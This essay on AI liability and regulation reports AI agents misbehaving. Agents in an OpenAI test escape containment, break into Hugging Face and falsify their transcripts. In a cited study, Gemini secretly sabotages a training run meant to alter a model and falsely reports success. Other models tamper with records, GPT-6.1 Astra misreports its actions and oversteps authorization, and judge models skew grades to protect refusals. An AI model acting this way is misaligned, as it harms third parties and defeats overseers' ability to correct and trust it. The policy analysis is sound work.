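California's reporting law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. Arnold and Llerena explain that all three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and its known costs are far below $1 billion.

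The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In October, Bastians and Herbosch reported that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, so deception is now easier to show. The increased risk is still hard to establish, because a developer has to judge how much it can infer from one break-in about the risk of a far larger disaster.

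California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. LawAI recommends making developers report incidents with any of their general models, including those still in training. Developers would have to report when a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. They would also have to keep reasonable systems for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

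### Can a developer say that it lost control?

Reporting an escape informs the government but doesn't compensate anybody. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into a cloud service and corrupts the private files of a retired teacher in Lille. The Product Liability Directive covers this kind of damage, but the developer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

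Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asked whether, for AI, it is enough for a company to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

An older case, *Veedfald* (2001), helps both sides. In it, the EU's Court of Justice considered the equivalent defence in the 1985 directive. A Danish hospital had ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid. The fluid came from a pharmacy belonging to the same public authority as the hospital, and the authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation. The Court disagreed, so a developer probably can't escape liability just because it used a product in its own organisation. But the Court also said that the defence covers cases where someone else takes a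 product out of the manufacturing process, or where people use it against the maker's wishes before it is finished. That could cover a model that escapes from a test and attacks a cloud service, since the model is unfinished and its developer didn't want the attack.

A stolen prototype car is a weak comparison for a model that escapes on its own. If a thief runs somebody over in the prototype, the theft is a good reason to excuse the manufacturer, but if the car drives itself out of the yard because its software is faulty, the escape is part of the defect. Excusing the manufacturer in that case would mean that makers were less liable the less control they had over their products.

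A court could follow Gori's second suggestion and allow the defence only to a developer that had taken adequate precautions. That would be fairer to the teacher, although it would turn strict liability into something close to negligence. It would help Hugging Face very little, because only individuals can claim under the directive, and a company has to sue under other law.

### Negligence and hacking law

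A negligence claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had released anything. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused a loss. Hugging Face would have a strong opening argument, because OpenAI resumed the test three days before the intrusion, after agents had already taken over one of OpenAI's own systems. The amount of compensation is less certain, because most of the loss is probably staff time, investigators' fees and lost business. German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and many American courts also limit compensation for it.

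Laws against hacking don't depend on release either, but they usually require intent or knowledge. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's computers this way would commit a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is harder to say who had the necessary intent when an AI agent broke in without being told to. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case and should test it. It also wants Congress to amend the law to cover companies that recklessly cause such break-ins through AI agents.

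California has partly dealt with the problem. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

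The suit relies on California's computer-crime law and on a newer provision, in force since January. Under that provision, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant can't argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new provision removes one defence, but the group still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly and without permission". That may be why it alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, as described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court could find that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving inside its own network but didn't know they would attack Hugging Face. The court may also have to decide whether a group that doesn't own the computers can bring this claim.

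Kim van Sparrentak and other members of the European Parliament want a liability act that explicitly covers testing and development. Under such an act, the teacher in Lille wouldn't have to argue about whether the developer had put the model into service. The drafters would have to decide whether she must prove negligence. If she must, a careful developer whose model escaped anyway would pay nothing, and she would bear the loss.

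### Who decided to continue the test?

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened some of the rules and chose to continue after each warning. They call the incident a failure of ordinary safeguards. They say an investigation that starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up supplying the company's defence.

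Their timeline supports much of this. Stopping the test on 27 June or leaving it off on 7 July required no advance in alignment research. The language also matters in court, since a company that blames its agents is close to arguing that it lacked intent or lost control.

They go too far when they say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Some of the agents got around the measures that separated them from one another and falsified their transcripts, and OpenAI found one still active six days after shutting down the research models. This doesn't prove that the agents were uncontrollable, but it does show that they were harder to control than ordinary software. Managers can also make a bad decision about a model because they don't understand what it will do. An investigator can ask why staff resumed the test, which matters more for deciding who pays, and also why the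 agents attacked another company to pass it. The answer to the second question matters for the next developer, whose managers may get no warning.

### Protecting the network instead of the customer

A paint factory must control what it puts into a river, whether or not it sells the paint. The environment framing would treat the internet the same way. If a developer's agents entered other people's systems without permission, the developer would have to stop them, warn those affected and pay for the clean-up, even if the model had never been released.

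Such a rule would also cover costs that no one sues over. Suppose a test has a 2 per cent chance of letting agents into a cloud service that 20,000 companies use. After a break-in, each company spends €1,000 checking its own systems. That is €20 million in total, so the expected cost to outsiders is €400,000 per test. Better isolation would cost the developer €100,000 and halve the risk, saving outsiders €200,000, so it is worth buying. But few companies will hire a lawyer over €1,000, and the developer won't buy the isolation for their sake if it doesn't expect to pay for their checks. A regulator could require the isolation or charge the developer for the checks.

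In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. He hadn't been careless and wasn't selling the water, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. English judges have since confined this rule to disputes between occupiers of land, so Parliament would probably have to extend it to software.

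A legislature could also keep the research exemption but make it depend on containment. REACH, a product law, already does roughly this by exempting scientific research only under controlled conditions. An AI developer could run tests without meeting the full set of product duties as long as the tests stayed inside the test environment. It would have to log every connection that left that environment and let an inspector see the logs. It would also have to stop the test as soon as agents reached the internet without permission, which for OpenAI would have been on 26 May.

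The comparison with factories has limits. Regulators often permit some pollution, but no number of break-ins is acceptable. An inspector can also trace a pipe to its factory, whereas Hugging Face could not say whose agent was responsible when it disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI had logs, monitoring staff and a reputation to protect, and it came forward. Someone running an open-weight model on rented computers might have none of these, and the victim might never find out who should pay for the damage.

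## Rare, severe failures of a single model

A rule that protects the shared network can force a developer to contain its tests. But most environmental rules rely on measured levels, and one model with a hidden fault can do great harm before any level rises. EU air-quality law, for example, allows the daily average of PM10, a type of dust, to exceed 50 micrograms per cubic metre on at most 35 days a year. This suits dust from thousands of exhausts and chimneys, but monitoring average air quality would not have warned people in Bhopal, India, before gas escaped from a pesticide plant one night in December 1984 and killed thousands of them.

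Suppose 30 electricity companies use the same AI agent to balance their grids, and a regulator accurately counts harmful errors by all the AI agents in the industry. For two years the rate stays at three per million actions. Then, on a cold, windless evening, the agent encounters a combination of breakdowns it has never encountered before and disconnects a third of the power stations it controls.

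Commons governance has a similar weakness because it learns from repeated small failures. If an irrigator takes too much water, the neighbours lose a little, and the group can change the rota next season. The groups that Ostrom studied could survive many such mistakes, but changing the rules after an irreversible event would not undo the harm. A long run of years without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of 20 years without one is 98 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 50, it is still 67 per cent.

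Environmental law has some rules for accidents. After a chemical plant released dioxin near Seveso in Italy in 1976, European lawmakers required operators of sites with large stocks of dangerous substances to plan how to prevent major accidents. But those rules put duties on the operator of a particular plant, so they resemble product rules more than limits on pollution.

### One model out of twelve

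In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct by AI agents in simulated workplaces. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and one works at the UK's AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team plans a training run that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected, and the project leader has restricted its posts in the discussion. In one run, the agent noticed that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it against the approved version. It put a file of zeros there, so that the training removed nothing, and reported that the job completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the leader asked whether the run had used the approved file.

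The researchers ran each of 12 models through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs and openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The average rate of secret sabotage, 12 in 240 or 5 per cent, therefore obscures Gemini's rate of 55 per cent.

The faults also depended on the situation. In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to remove from the records a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst model for sabotage, tampered in only six.

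These figures don't show how often such failures happen in real offices. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, and they developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models may have faults in scenarios that nobody has tried. Even in this scenario, a model that sabotaged nothing in 20 runs could have a true sabotage rate as high as 14 per cent. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the training in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too few runs to tell whether this made any difference.

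### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI found a fault of this kind before customers did. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than the previous version on honesty and on staying within what the user had authorized. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It pushed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

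This is the best recent example of what a check before release can do. One decision kept the fault from reaching any customer, without anyone having to be hurt first. A regulator watching the web or the economy couldn't have done the same, because the model hadn't yet affected either.

However, OpenAI made the decision voluntarily. No law required it to get permission before releasing the model, and OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal safety practices go beyond current legal requirements. A company can also relax a standard it set for itself. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

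### How a fault gets past the tests

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were common enough to show up in tests, but a rarer fault may not be. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million tasks. A developer that runs 100,000 test tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the fault will appear about ten times daily. Most of those failures might only spoil a spreadsheet, but one could happen in a task involving a power grid.

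More tests help only if they include the conditions that trigger the fault, and testers can't list every combination of breakdowns on a real grid. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during it, as Korzekwa warned. Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model never mentioned being tested, but they acknowledge that it could have recognised a test without saying so. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

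Developers often use one model to judge another's behaviour, and the judge can fail too. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The right answer was always "no". Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74 per cent of the time when the judge was told that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, but only 3 per cent of the time when it was told they would use a "yes" to do so.

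A stricter definition of following instructions greatly reduced these errors. Judges from other companies made far fewer of them to begin with, although all the transcripts involved values that Claude models tend to defend. A developer that uses its own models to grade safety tests would still be wise to check some of the grades by hand.

One response is to require evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, or organised arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

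### When the loss is bigger than the company

If a severe fault does get through, product law makes the developer pay, but only until its money runs out. Suppose a company with assets of $1 trillion releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The company can't pay more than it owns, so the most it can expect to pay is

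1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If better testing could remove the risk for $2 billion, it would save the public five times its price, but a company that considered only its own finances would skip it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The gap between the public's loss and the company's grows with the size of the disaster, because a $100 trillion loss would cost the company no more than a $10 trillion one. The worst disasters might also leave no court to hear the claim.

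### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI. He would also let courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a disaster too large to pay for. American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless defendants, but Weil would drop that condition in these cases.

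The idea is to collect the missing money while the company can still pay. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss, *A* the company's assets and *q* the chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the right award for each near miss is roughly

*p* × (*L* − *A*) / *q*

In the example, *p* × (*L* − *A*) is $9 billion. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the award should be $90 billion. The company then expects to pay $9 billion for near misses and $1 billion for the disaster. The total of $10 billion equals the full expected harm, and the $2 billion of testing becomes well worth its cost. This also answers Wentworth's complaint that punitive damages work like a ban. A single award is far larger than the harm from the accident that led to it, but the company's expected payments are no more than the expected harm.

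This works only if near misses are fairly common. If *q* is only 0.5 per cent, the award comes to $1.8 trillion, which the company can't pay either. If a model's first visible failure is the disaster, there would never be an award.

Courts would also struggle to estimate the risk. A jury that put it at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would award $900 million instead of $90 billion, and experts could probably defend either estimate. Companies would have a strong reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly, which would undermine the incident reporting that regulators are trying to encourage.

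In the United States, the Constitution may be an even bigger obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages will seldom be lawful if they are at least ten times the victim's compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's side can cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld a $10 million award for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But that scheme threatened losses in the millions of dollars, far less than a disaster that might have struck the whole country.

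### Insurance and the nuclear pool

A government could instead make developers buy insurance against severe accidents. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer before covering it and to charge less for a safer model. The premium is due every year, so it affects the developer's decisions even without a near miss.

Insurers would struggle to price this cover because they set prices from past losses, and there has never been an AI disaster of this size. They could also run out of money, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. A law could require a smaller amount of cover, such as $50 billion, but the insurer would then lose the same $50 billion whether the damage came to $50 billion or $10 trillion, so it would have little reason to pay for precautions that prevent only the larger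 disaster.

American nuclear operators pool the cost of severe accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor it runs, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any loss above that.

The pool gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are careful. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry also set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI developers who had to pay for one another's disasters might set up a similar institute, and their engineers would know better than most officials where to look for problems.

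Critics of the Act see the cap as a subsidy, because the public bears the risk above it. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than $150 billion, roughly ten times what the American pool holds. An AI pool would also have far fewer members. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could pay at most half of a $10 trillion loss, even if their shares kept their full value after the disaster. Developers might also be unwilling to let rivals' inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

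### Is the race itself a commons problem?

People who prefer the environment framing can fairly reply that a single model may cause the disaster, but competition between laboratories is one reason a company would release it too soon, and no rule about one product removes that pressure.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of testing, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of the $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that added risk is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its own $1 trillion, so its share is $100 million. Skipping the testing therefore leaves the developer $100 million ahead and everyone else $900 million worse off. If it tests for the month while four rivals don't, it loses sales and still faces the risk they create. Developers are in the same position as Hardin's herders, except that they use up a shared margin of safety instead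 of grass.

This commons has better prospects than the web. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they know one another and expect to keep competing for years, which makes them more like the villages Ostrom studied. The boundary is less secure, because an American agreement would not bind Chinese developers.

### The November proposals

In November 2026 the leaders of the two best-known laboratories described the problem in similar terms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods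 and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. They add that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without a monitor and a penalty, each company would still gain by going a little further than it had promised. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may also be breaking competition law, so they would probably need government approval.

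OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which comes from the same quantity that pretraining lowers:

perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*(next token))

A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A lower score means better prediction, and OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is an average, so it has the same weakness as the air-quality limit. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in honesty, and a fault that appears on one passage in a million would barely change the score. A limit on perplexity might slow the race and leave more time for testing, but somebody would still have to test each model.

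On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), which quotes the announcement, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

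Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through five principles that Amodei also proposes for legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The first three are duties on each developer, much like product rules. The last two are closer to a fishing quota. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

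Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has a more basic objection. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take a slowdown of many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown by America alone would end too soon, and the two countries would probably need an agreement.

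Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement to do so. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If China's government insisted on racing, Lifland would continue as slowly as possible without losing. To follow that plan, American officials would need to know how far ahead their own companies were, and misjudging this by a few months could use up most of the lead.
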